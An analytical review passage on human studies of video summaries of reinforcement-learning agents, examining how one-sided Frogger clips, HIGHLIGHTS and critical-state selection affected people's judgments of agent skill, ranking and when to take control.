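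The practice question has the least satisfactory check, which counts the agent's deaths but leaves out lives lost to the move limit. This excludes 70 percent of the high-vision agent's lost lives and so misses its main fault. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it stayed out of it, so participants who answered that it needed practice there moved further from the "correct" answer. Yet Sequeira and Gervasio describe jumping onto logs as this agent's greatest difficulty. A poor score on this question can therefore reflect a better understanding of the agent than the death count provides.

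### How far answers were from the agents' records

For the time and practice questions, the researchers compared two distributions over the four regions, one based on the participants' answers and the other on the agent's record. They obtained both with the Boltzmann formula, which gives region i the share

exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(xⱼ/τ),

where xᵢ is the proportion of participants who ticked the region, or the agent's figure for it. The constant τ, known as the temperature, controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. A low temperature exaggerates them more.

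They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ).

If an agent's distribution is 70 percent river and 30 percent road, and the participants' is the reverse, M is 50 percent each and the divergence is about 0.12. Identical distributions give 0. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, gives the upper limit as log 2, which equals 1 with base-2 logarithms. Sequeira and Gervasio call the divergence "essentially a distance metric", although strictly its square root is the metric. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses the square root, which also runs from 0 to 1. In the example it would be 0.34, so a moderate-looking divergence can correspond to a fairly large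 distance.

A bigger problem is that Sequeira and Gervasio don't report the temperature, τ. If τ were 1 and the figures for the time question were proportions between 0 and 1, the divergence couldn't exceed about 0.16, even if participants got everything backwards. The reported divergences for this question go up to 0.77, so the conversion must have exaggerated differences much more than a temperature of 1 would. Suppose 60 percent of participants tick the river, 40 percent tick the road and nobody ticks anything else. With a temperature of 0.1, the river's share becomes 88 percent, so a large divergence doesn't mean that nearly everyone was wrong.

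For the level and help questions, the researchers rescaled the ratings and the performance figures to run from 0 to 1 and treated each as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They compared the curves using the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 if two curves coincide and approaches 1 as their overlap disappears. Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance with Given Means*, gives the formula for two such curves:

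H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

This distance depends on the widths of the curves as well as their means. One width measures disagreement among participants, and the other measures something unrelated, the variation in the agent's results from game to game. If every participant gave exactly the right rating, their curve would have no width, the square root in the formula would be 0, and H would be 1, the worst possible score.

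The fear-water agent presents a similar problem. It stayed on game level 1 and lost three lives in every game, so its performance curves have no width and H must be close to 1 whatever participants answer. The reported distances are 0.98 or 0.99 for all 11 kinds of summary, as expected, and can't be used to tell whether viewers judged this agent correctly.

Sequeira and Gervasio recognised that showing three agents together might have affected the individual ratings, so they also compared the agents with one another. They applied the Boltzmann formula separately to the agents' average ratings and to their performance figures, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the results. This avoids the problem with widths, but the divergence depends on the gaps between the agents as well as their order. With a temperature of 1, game levels of 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0 become shares of 91, 7 and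 2 percent. Average ratings of 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0 would put the agents in the right order but still give a divergence of about 0.25, because the gaps between the ratings are too small.

These distances concern whether answers were correct. To test whether the kind of summary changed the answers, the researchers used a chi-squared test for the regions and a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranked answers, for the ratings. They counted differences as significant only at p < 0.01 and applied a stricter threshold when comparing individual pairs of summaries. Both tests assume that answers are independent, which isn't quite true here because each participant judged six kinds of summary.

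The researchers report the distances without margins of error, and they chose their own cut-offs for "high" and "low" to pick out results for discussion. With about 42 people judging each kind of summary, a small difference between two distances could easily be due to chance.

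## What one-sided clips did to judgments in the Frogger experiment

With clips of maxima only, viewers judged the best of the three Frogger agents fairly well and the middling one very badly. With minima only, it was the other way round. This supports Sequeira and Gervasio's warning that one-sided clips can mislead people. Their results support the obvious remedy, showing some of each, much less consistently.

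The table gives the distance between viewers' answers and the agents' records for each kind of summary, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The two columns for level use the Hellinger distance and the rest use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Summary | Level, optimized | Level, high-vision | Ranking by level | Ranking by help needed | Weak spots, optimized | Weak spots, high-vision |
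|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
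| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All types | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Sequence | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The table has no separate columns for the fear-water agent because its level distances are close to 1 whatever viewers answered, and its weak-spot scores are also hard to interpret.

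### How good each agent is

In every maximum of the optimized and high-vision agents, the frog had a lilypad directly ahead. Someone watching the maxima therefore saw both frogs about to succeed, although the optimized agent reached game level 4.6 on average and the high-vision agent only 2.0. High ratings for both would be about right for the optimized agent and far too high for the high-vision agent, which fits the Hellinger distances of 0.27 and 0.95. These distances don't show whether answers were too high or too low, but the high-vision agent's record is near the bottom of the range, so answers this far from it were almost certainly too high.

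The minima of these two agents were also alike, and mostly showed the frog at the bottom of the screen, where neither agent looks impressive. Of all the summaries, the minima led to the most accurate judgments of the high-vision agent (0.48) and the least accurate judgments of the optimized agent (0.56). Sequeira and Gervasio say viewers appear to have underestimated the optimized agent when they saw only minima or only uncertain states.

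Clips of "certain" states, the other kind the researchers count as favourable, gave much the same result as maxima, with 0.45 for the optimized agent and 0.91 for the high-vision agent. So did clips of infrequent states, which are not defined as either favourable or adverse. The high-vision agent usually spent most of its time on the road, so its rarest states were on the logs, and the clips showed it after it had already crossed the road.

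Maxima thus helped viewers judge a strong agent, and minima a mediocre one, because those clips happened to resemble each agent's overall record. A viewer can't use this to choose a summary without already knowing how good the agent is.

The scores of 0.27 and 0.48 can't be compared directly, because the high-vision agent's results varied less, which affects its distances. Suppose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, and the researchers rescaled game levels over a range from 1 to 6. Viewers whose average rating was exactly right would then score 0.18 for the optimized agent but 0.41 for the high-vision agent, so 0.48 would be close to the best possible score for the high-vision agent.

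The kind of summary had a large effect on the ratings themselves. The researchers measured this effect with epsilon-squared, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. On the level question it was 0.32 for the optimized agent and 0.39 for the high-vision agent, but only 0.07 for the fear-water agent. The figures for the help question were almost identical. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the small effect to the fear-water agent's monotonous behaviour, since an agent that always does the same few things looks similar in every selection. This seems right, and it suggests a limit to how much one-sided selection can distort judgments. The researchers also cite the agent's distances of 0.99, but these add nothing to the argument.

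### Which agent is better

The ranking scores compare each agent's share of the ratings with its share of the record. On the level question, the optimized agent has nearly all of the record, so the score mostly measures whether viewers identified the best agent. On the help question, the fear-water agent has most of the record, so the score mostly measures whether viewers identified the worst agent.

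If viewers gave the right agent the highest average rating, that agent has at least a third of the share in their answers, so the divergence can't exceed about 0.46. That is the score when viewers rate all three agents equally but one agent has the entire share in the record. A higher score means that viewers rated another agent highest, perhaps by a small margin.

Minima scored 0.51 and 0.53, so viewers who saw only minima wrongly rated another agent above the optimized one and failed to recognize the fear-water agent as the one most in need of help. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, minima and infrequent moments can lead people to believe all the agents fail equally. When ratings are nearly tied, chance can easily put the wrong agent first.

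Maxima did better. They scored 0.03 on the help question, so viewers had no trouble identifying the worst agent, whose maxima never show it facing a lilypad. Their score of 0.28 on the level question would be expected if the optimized agent were almost tied with another, presumably the high-vision agent, since the two agents' maxima look the same.

Viewers who saw only states where the agent was certain ranked the agents as well as those who saw any balanced set, with scores of 0.09 and 0.02. But the same clips badly misled them about how good the high-vision agent was. This is the study's clearest case of a one-sided summary distorting one judgment and leaving another intact. Viewers could probably still rank the agents because of what the clips showed. The fear-water agent was certain only about when to avoid cars, while most of the optimized agent's certain states were in the river, so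 even an inattentive viewer could tell these two apart.

Frequent states scored a perfect 0.00 on the level question but 0.73 on the help question, while infrequent states scored 0.92 and 0.03. The scores differ this way even though one might expect the two questions to give the same ranking in reverse. Both failures involve the high-vision agent. Its frequent states show it on the road among cars, and viewers apparently thought it needed more help than the fear-water agent. Its infrequent states show it on the logs, and viewers apparently thought it could go further than the optimized agent. These are real reversals, not near-ties that the formula exaggerated into bad scores. Even if the researchers reported the square root of the divergence, as some software does, a ranking with the correct agent first could score at most 0.68, and 0.73 and 0.92 both exceed that.

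### Where an agent is weak

The optimized agent lost most of its lives in the river. Viewers who saw only its maxima identified this almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.01, even though maxima are moments when the agent is doing well. They probably named the region they had seen. The clips showed the frog on logs, because this agent also did best in the river.

The high-vision agent shows what happens when the two regions differ. About 68 percent (888 of 1,299) of the deaths that counted for this question were on the road. Viewers scored badly when the clips showed the river (0.47 for maxima, 0.63 for certain states and 0.75 for infrequent states) and well when they showed the road or the bottom of the screen (0.08 for minima, 0.16 for frequent states and 0.18 for uncertain states). The researchers didn't test this pattern directly, but it fits nearly every summary of these two agents that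 drew on a single type of moment.

The kind of summary significantly changed how many viewers said that the high-vision agent needed practice on the road and on each strip of grass, but not how many said it needed practice in the river. So a favourable summary of this agent may have misled people more by keeping them from thinking of the road than by making them suspect the river.

The same pattern appears in viewers' answers about where each agent normally spends its time. The high-vision agent spent most of its time on the road. Viewers who saw its uncertain states, which occurred near the left edge of the road, were almost exactly right, with a distance of 0.04 from the correct answer. The distance was 0.70 for viewers who saw maxima or certain states and 0.77 for those who saw infrequent states. It was 0.60 for minima, probably because they made the bottom of the screen look like the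 agent's usual place. Frequent states were an exception, because they came from the road but still led to a distance of 0.55.

Viewers seem to have treated the places in the clips as typical of the player. This resembles the selection neglect in Enke's number experiment, except that the Frogger viewers didn't know the selection rule. Without other information, it is reasonable to guess that four clips are typical.

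The weak-spot scores cannot distinguish a group that saw no faults in a player from a group that saw faults everywhere, which is a serious problem for judging one-sided summaries. Viewers could leave all four regions unticked if they thought a player needed no practice. The formula that converts ticks into shares gives each region 25 percent whether everyone ticks all four or nobody ticks any. The 0.47 for the high-vision agent's maxima could therefore mean that viewers suspected the wrong region or that they thought the agent had nothing to improve, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

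The scores for the fear-water agent are even harder to use. They range from 0.44 to 0.80, and the worst is for minima. This agent usually died when a car hit it on its way from the middle strip of grass, but the questionnaire labelled the road as the place for "avoiding cars". A viewer who correctly saw that the frog was bad at avoiding cars might well have ticked a region where the record shows few deaths. The agent's greatest difficulty was getting onto the logs, but no selection of clips made that clear. Sequeira and Gervasio report that the summaries gave people the impression that it needed practice everywhere equally.

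### Whether mixing the clips helped

Sequeira and Gervasio recommend drawing clips from both ends of a scale. The best evidence for this is the ratings of individual agents on the help question, where lower scores are better. Clips of maxima alone scored 0.31 for the optimized agent and 0.57 for the high-vision agent, and clips of minima alone scored 0.40 and 0.30. Two maxima and two minima together scored 0.14 and 0.27, better than either one-sided set for both agents. Certain and uncertain states together scored better still, at 0.04 and 0.20.

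On the level question, mixing was only a compromise. All three balanced sets gave errors between 0.31 and 0.35 for the optimized agent and between 0.71 and 0.73 for the high-vision agent. For maxima and minima, the balanced set did worse than the better one-sided set and better than the worse one for both agents. Its average error over the two agents was 0.52, the same as for minima alone. Mixing is still useful when nobody knows which one-sided set would suit the agent, because it avoids the worst errors, but viewers of the balanced sets still misjudged the high-vision agent badly.

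Showing both kinds of clips did not reliably help viewers locate an agent's weak spots. Viewers who saw maxima and minima together located the high-vision agent's deaths very well (0.03, where lower is better) but the optimized agent's very badly (0.47). For the optimized agent, maxima alone (0.01) and minima alone (0.35) both gave better results. Averaged over the two agents, the balanced set scored 0.25, against 0.24 for maxima and 0.22 for minima. Showing certain and uncertain states together also did poorly for the optimized agent (0.35). The researchers cite the 0.03 in favour of balanced sets but don't discuss the 0.47.

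It is unclear why the balanced summary did worse than both one-sided summaries. It had room for only two clips of each kind, and the diversity rule may have picked different clips from those in the other summaries. A single unrepresentative clip could account for the result. Or viewers who saw the frog in several regions may have ticked several regions, or none, which would push the score towards that of a group with no opinion.

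People who saw both frequent and infrequent states did best overall. They located both agents' deaths almost perfectly (0.01 and 0.04) and ranked the agents well on both questions (0.06 and 0.06), which is why Sequeira and Gervasio single out frequency as a useful dimension. However, this set balances common and rare moments rather than good and bad ones. People may have done well more because the common moments come closest to ordinary play than because the set was balanced. Those who saw only frequent states had the lowest average distance on the level question (0.43 over the two agents) but the worst ranking on the help question.

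The summary with one clip of each type was longer and more varied than the other highlight summaries, but it scored 0.52 for ranking by level, which means that viewers put another agent above the optimized one. The researchers suspect that the variety confused people, and that the clips of infrequent and uncertain states led them to underrate the agents. They call the results poor overall, which is somewhat harsh, because the summary had the second-lowest average distance across the three agents on the time question, 0.17, and scored 0.09 for the optimized agent on the help question. The result doesn't show that more footage is harmful, because the summary differed in both length and variety, with six clips instead of four but only one of each type.

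Viewers who saw the single sequence ranked the agents well (0.12 and 0.02) and located the optimized agent's deaths almost perfectly (0.01), but their answers about the high-vision agent's level were far off (0.91). These scores resemble those for certain states and, less closely, maxima, as expected, since the sequence always ends at something the agent values. Sequeira and Gervasio call it a short but accurate depiction of an agent's strategy. That seems fair for comparing agents, but it doesn't show how often the agent completes such a sequence.

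### Viewers' confidence

Viewers didn't seem to notice when a summary had misled them. The kind of summary did not significantly affect their confidence ratings (p = 0.047; the study's threshold was 0.01). Viewers who saw infrequent states apparently ranked the wrong agent first, but were about as confident as the other viewers.

Sequeira and Gervasio do report one large difference: viewers were most confident after the sequence and least confident after the summary of all types (p = 0.00075). Eleven kinds of summary make 55 pairs, and correcting a threshold of 0.01 for 55 comparisons lowers it to 0.00018. Unless the reported p-value already includes this correction, the difference doesn't meet the study's own standard. It is also the largest of the 55 differences, and they picked it out after an overall test found nothing significant.

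Taken at face value, the confidence results show that people felt surest after watching a single continuous run, which was easy to follow but gave them a wrong idea of one agent's level. They may have felt sure more because the video was coherent than because it revealed much about the agent. Anyone who has to act on a summary therefore needs to know how the clips were chosen, however sure they feel.

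### How well the conclusion holds up

Some clear cases are enough to show that one-sided clips *can* mislead, and the study has them. The strongest is the ratings of the high-vision agent's level. Minima and uncertain states produced ratings significantly different from those for other summaries, the distances rose from 0.48 with minima to 0.95 with maxima, and the content of the clips explains why. This result would hold even if the measurements were fairly noisy.

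Claims about which summary is best are much weaker. Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether answers differed between summaries, not whether one summary produced more accurate answers than another. They note that minima and uncertain states changed viewers' answers the most, and take this as a sign that showing hard situations is important. But minima made the ratings of the optimized agent worse. A summary can change answers the most because it is unusually informative or unusually misleading.

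The study reports 154 distances across the agents, questions and kinds of summary, so some would look impressive by chance. A difference such as 0.06 versus 0.10 isn't a good reason to choose one kind of summary over another. Patterns that recur across agents and questions are more trustworthy, such as the balanced sets avoiding the extreme errors on the level question.

Another complication is that viewers may have arrived with their own idea of how a normal Frogger player performs, as Sequeira and Gervasio point out. Viewers also always saw the three agents side by side, so even the ranking scores don't show how people would judge an agent they watched alone, which is how most people see a product demonstration. Without a weaker agent for comparison, viewers might think even more highly of an agent in a favourable summary, or they might be more cautious about it.

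The side-by-side design was also fairer than many real demonstrations, because each page applied the same kind of selection to all three agents. A company that shows its own system's successes next to a rival's failures would give viewers a harder ranking task than any in this study. The good ranking scores for certain states don't show how well viewers would do in that situation.

### Later work by the same researchers

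Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Frogger experiment. The researchers moved on to agents that use neural networks and to more complicated games, but they mostly analysed whole runs and did not test how people judge video summaries.

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. It destroyed its main target in 36 percent of 1,000 test runs, lost all its units in 25 percent and ran out of time in the rest. The researchers grouped the runs by how measures such as the agent's confidence and its estimate of value changed over time. In some groups, the agent captured aircraft early and used them to destroy the target, while in others it captured tanks and then wandered around. They argue that someone who looked only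 at overall statistics would miss these differences. Someone who saw clips from only one group would miss them too, but would at least know the agent often fails if they were also given the 36 percent figure.

In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) applied similar methods to other games, including Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. They divided 1,000 stretches of play, each ending with a lost life, into five groups. The largest group had 451 stretches with an average score of about 12 points, and another had 226 with an average of 318. Both groups came from the same agent early in the game, but it would look like a poor player in clips from the first and an excellent one in clips from the second. The grouping didn't use the scores, so this method can find such contrasts without first sorting runs into successes and failures.

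The later work also defines a good moment differently. In Frogger, a state counted as a maximum if the agent valued it more than the states that could follow it. The newer method scales each value against the lowest and highest values in all the recorded runs, so a high score means that the agent values that moment highly compared with the rest of its record. It separately measures how fast value is rising or falling. The scores still depend on the agent's own estimates, which can be as misleading as the fear-water agent's were.

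Both papers say the Frogger study found that a diversity of measures helped people understand an agent's competence. That summary is generous, given how viewers ranked the agents after seeing one clip of every type. The 2022 paper states that it did not include a user study and calls its experiments a necessary first step towards finding out what such analyses can reveal. The 2023 paper is also a computational study, written mainly for specialists who design agents.

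## Summaries made of the moments where the agent's choice matters most

Sequeira and Gervasio defined "good" and "bad" moments in Frogger by how highly the agent valued its situation. Another approach selects moments when a wrong action would leave the agent much worse off, whether or not things are going well. For example, the choice between hopping left and right matters little to a frog on an empty strip of grass, but a lot when a car is about to hit it. This method doesn't directly favour escapes or deaths, so the mix of the two depends largely on the agent.

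Two groups published versions of this idea in 2018. Amir and Amir wanted to help people choose between agents, while Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use an agent and when to take control from it.

### How to tell when a choice matters

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state s as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

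I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

They illustrate this with driving. Missing a turn in a city matters little if the next turn gets the driver there at about the same time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay.

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a chosen threshold. Their measure reflects how much the agent would lose by acting at random, while Amir and Amir's reflects how much it would lose by making the worst possible move. The difference shows up in three invented situations from Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase:

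| Situation | Q-values of the four moves | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 1,000, 990, 980, 970 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| One fatal move | 1,000, 980, 970, 50 | 950 | 250 | 20 |
| One safe move | 1,000, 100, 60, 40 | 960 | 700 | 900 |

All three measures rank the corridor last. The difference between the highest and lowest values is almost the same for the two dangerous situations, although a player would have to be unlucky or careless to die in one and skilful to survive the other. The measure that uses the average separates these two situations clearly.

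The last column comes from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020). Huber and colleagues found that Amir and Amir's measure worked poorly in a version of Pac-Man with nine actions instead of four. Many of the nine overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, and two of the three agents clearly neglected some of them. An agent that hardly ever tries an action has little basis for estimating its value, so the lowest Q-value may be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. But if "left" and "up-left" are the only safe moves and lead to the same place, the gap between their Q-values is close to zero and the state looks unimportant.

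Researchers still adjust the measure to the game. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used the lowest Q-value for a driving game and the second-highest for Pac-Man.

Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that doesn't need Q-values. A state is critical if the agent's choice of action there has low entropy, meaning that the agent nearly always does the same thing. (The evenness measure from the Frogger study is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1.) Consistency alone is a poor sign of high stakes, because an agent may repeat an action even where other actions would work as well. Huang and colleagues therefore train their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents act consistently only where random actions would lose more reward than the bonus adds. Even so, they found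 the definition based on Q-values more reliable in practice.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent plays. In their experiments it ran through 50 games and kept five clips:

1. At each step, the algorithm calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets in. If the summary is full, the state gets in only if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it replaces.
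3. The algorithm makes a clip of 40 consecutive states, with ten after the chosen state and the rest leading up to it.
4. It then skips about 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

Because the algorithm skips some states after selecting one, it can miss the most important moment of an event. If importance rises as a ghost closes in, the algorithm may select an early moment of the chase and then skip the closest encounter. Huber and colleagues avoided this by recording 10,000 steps of play first and then selecting states starting with the highest-ranked.

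The most important moments in a game may be much alike, so a summary of five clips could be repetitive. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose a summary includes a ghost escape with importance 900 and a power-pellet clip with importance 400, and the agent then makes another ghost escape with importance 870. Basic HIGHLIGHTS would drop the pellet clip if it was the least important of the five. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes, rejects the new one because 870 is less than 900, and keeps the pellet clip.

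### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the method with three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people compared each pair of agents three times, once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with clips picked at random, and once with the first clips from the agent's play. The videos didn't show the score, so participants had to judge the agents by how they played.

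The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with first-seen clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half the viewers of first-seen clips chose correctly, about 92 percent would do so with HIGHLIGHTS, or about 70 percent if the half were viewers of random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when viewers compared the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips.

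Clips from the start of play misled people most when they compared the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to judge. Viewers often described the better agent as taking risks, and Amir and Amir think it did so mainly early in the game. The clips showed what a person would see by watching from the start for a limited time, and weren't chosen to make either agent look good or bad. This result is worrying for anyone who judges an agent by watching it for a few minutes.

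A second experiment, with 48 other people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the basic version and with random clips. This time both versions beat random clips on all three pairs, with overall odds ratios of 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.06 for the basic version. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only on the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high. Viewers explained their choices by saying they had seen a ghost catch the weaker agent or the stronger one eat ghosts.

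These explanations suggest that the method works because a close encounter with a ghost gives a poor agent a chance to fail visibly, whereas in an empty corridor it looks much like a good one. But they also mean that viewers judged partly by outcomes, and with five clips per agent, a single death can determine their judgment.

Huber and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that used neural networks and pursued different goals, such as eating only power pellets. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the better agent an average of 2.1 times out of 3. Viewers of random clips averaged 1.63, only slightly more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also tested clips overlaid with heat maps showing which parts of the screen influenced the agent. With this overlay, viewers chose correctly 71 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 65 percent with random clips, a smaller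 difference that was no longer significant.

HIGHLIGHTS did poorly in a Frogger study reported in *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021). The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000, but all three could play reasonably well. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips struggled to identify the better player. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir suspect was because of one clip in which the frog leapt between logs without apparent purpose. In a separate test, HIGHLIGHTS had helped people compare Frogger agents whose skills differed more.

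Clips of important moments may therefore fail to reveal the better agent, even when the two agents' scores differ greatly. Two competent agents may take the same correct action whenever the stakes are high, and differ in score because of many small decisions that the clips don't show. Viewers did significantly better with clips of moments where the two agents would have acted differently.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was still a standard benchmark seven years after its publication. Admoni and colleagues compared it with summaries that a language model had written from records of an agent's behaviour. Of 192 participants, 75.5 percent preferred the written summaries for understanding the agent, but the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in how well people matched them to agents.

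### Confidence and accuracy

In Amir and Amir's first experiment, participants were less confident with the misleading first-seen clips than with HIGHLIGHTS on two of the three pairs of agents, so confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. They were significantly more confident with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS on one pair, and significantly less confident on another. When they compared the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games, they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on every pair, but their confidence didn't detectably differ.

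People were more confident about the easiest pair with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with the basic version, but not significantly more accurate. Some of this extra confidence could have been justified, since nearly everyone may have answered correctly already.

Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. This is consistent with Enke's finding that people forget about numbers they can't see, and with the Frogger viewers, who were just as confident when they had apparently ranked the wrong agent first. Similarly, a later study by Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence between the group that struggled and the group that did much better. In another later study, by Admoni and colleagues, people who read the text were more confident about one of three agents but not significantly more accurate.

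*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for agents that operate a computer for the user. The interface spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Viewers' sense that they understand an agent is therefore weak evidence that a summary has helped them judge it accurately.

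### Deciding whether to trust an agent and when to take over

Huang and colleagues asked when people should take over from an agent, a more practical question than which agent is better. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know when to grab the wheel, and may do harm by grabbing it when the car is driving safely. They reasoned that people who see what an agent does in the situations it treats as critical can leave it alone in similar situations and step in during critical situations they were not shown.

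In their first experiment, 72 people judged an agent that played Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The researchers put together five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one kind of error. One set showed only correct behaviour, one left out a situation that should have been critical, two included situations that weren't critical, and one showed the agent making a wrong move. A sixth group saw no situations and read only that the agent won 95 percent of the time.

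Compared with people who saw only correct behaviour, those who saw the wrong move trusted the agent much less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (all p < 0.0001). The set paired the wrong move with a correct one, so half of what these viewers saw was a mistake. They had no information about how often such mistakes happened, and the experiment can't show whether their trust fell by the right amount.

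The other errors had no significant effect on these ratings. People whose set was missing a critical situation trusted the agent about as much as those who saw the correct set. This group and the group shown unnecessary critical situations were both somewhat more inclined to take control when it mattered, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

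Seeing correct examples didn't stop people from intervening needlessly either. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act properly in a critical situation still said they would take over in a similar one.

The second experiment used two agents that steered a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and the other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once every 640. The less trained agent crashed only about 9 percent more often, but it failed in some simple situations that the other handled. Many crashes were unavoidable because neither agent could brake.

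Sixty people judged both agents. A third of them saw ten critical states for each agent, a third saw ten random states, and the rest watched one minute of continuous driving. To choose the critical states, the researchers took the most critical 10 percent of 10,000 time steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar situations, and showed the most critical state from each group.

Participants then rated how likely they were to take control in a series of traffic situations. In the seven situations that called for a particular action, only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). Watching a minute of ordinary driving, which is probably how most people would choose to check such a car, didn't produce this difference.

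The trust ratings were less clear. People who had seen critical states tended to favour the better agent, but not significantly. They did agree significantly more with that agent about which situations were critical.

The main result shows that people became more wary of the worse agent, but not that they would step in at the right moments. The test combined all seven situations, and Huang and colleagues name only two of them as examples of places where the worse agent failed and the better one didn't. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined overall to take over from either agent, which avoids needless interventions if the agent can cope but is dangerous if it can't.

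### What high-stakes clips leave out

Neither 2018 study asked people to estimate an agent's score, success rate or crash rate. The studies give evidence that high-stakes clips help people choose between agents and be wary of the worse one, but not that the clips help people judge how good an agent is in absolute terms.

Viewers of these summaries will probably misjudge how competent an agent is in absolute terms, even when they can tell which of two agents is better. Suppose one Pac-Man agent dies in 10 percent of its close encounters with ghosts and another in 50 percent, and a viewer sees five random encounters for each. The second agent's clips will show more deaths about 88 percent of the time, so the viewer will usually see which agent handles ghosts better. But the clips don't show whether such encounters happen once a minute or once an hour, which largely determines how long each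 agent survives. A viewer who takes the clips as typical will think that both agents are constantly in danger.

This can even distort the ranking, because a careful driver has few emergencies, and a summary made only of emergencies doesn't show how well the driver avoids them. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choices on specific events, and recommended that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

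A more basic problem is that the agent's own Q-values determine which moments count as important. Suppose a poorly trained agent gives its four moves values of 620, 610, 605 and 600 in a situation where the last move is fatal. The importance is only 20, so the algorithm will skip it, even though the agent may well die there. The summary may therefore omit a weak agent's most dangerous blind spots.

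One of Amir and Amir's results may reflect this weakness. When participants rated how helpful different summaries were, they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the first-seen and random clips only for the strongest agent. This could be because the other two agents had less accurate Q-values, although Amir and Amir also point out that weaker agents have fewer skills to show.

Huang and colleagues think users can learn from the situations missing from a summary. If a self-driving car's critical states don't include red lights, the passenger should wonder whether it will stop for them. This works only if the passenger notices the absence, and in the Pong experiment, trust did not fall significantly when a critical situation was missing. Huang and colleagues concede that their approach demands a lot of mental effort from users, who have to know the task well and generalise correctly from a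 few examples.

Someone or something other than the agent could judge the stakes instead. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance estimates of several agents. For agents that carry out long tasks for a user, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives a language model the record of a task and instructs it to pick the one decision that the user most needs to confirm, such as a breach of an explicit instruction. The choice then depends on how well the model understands what the user cares about, rather than on the agent's own values.

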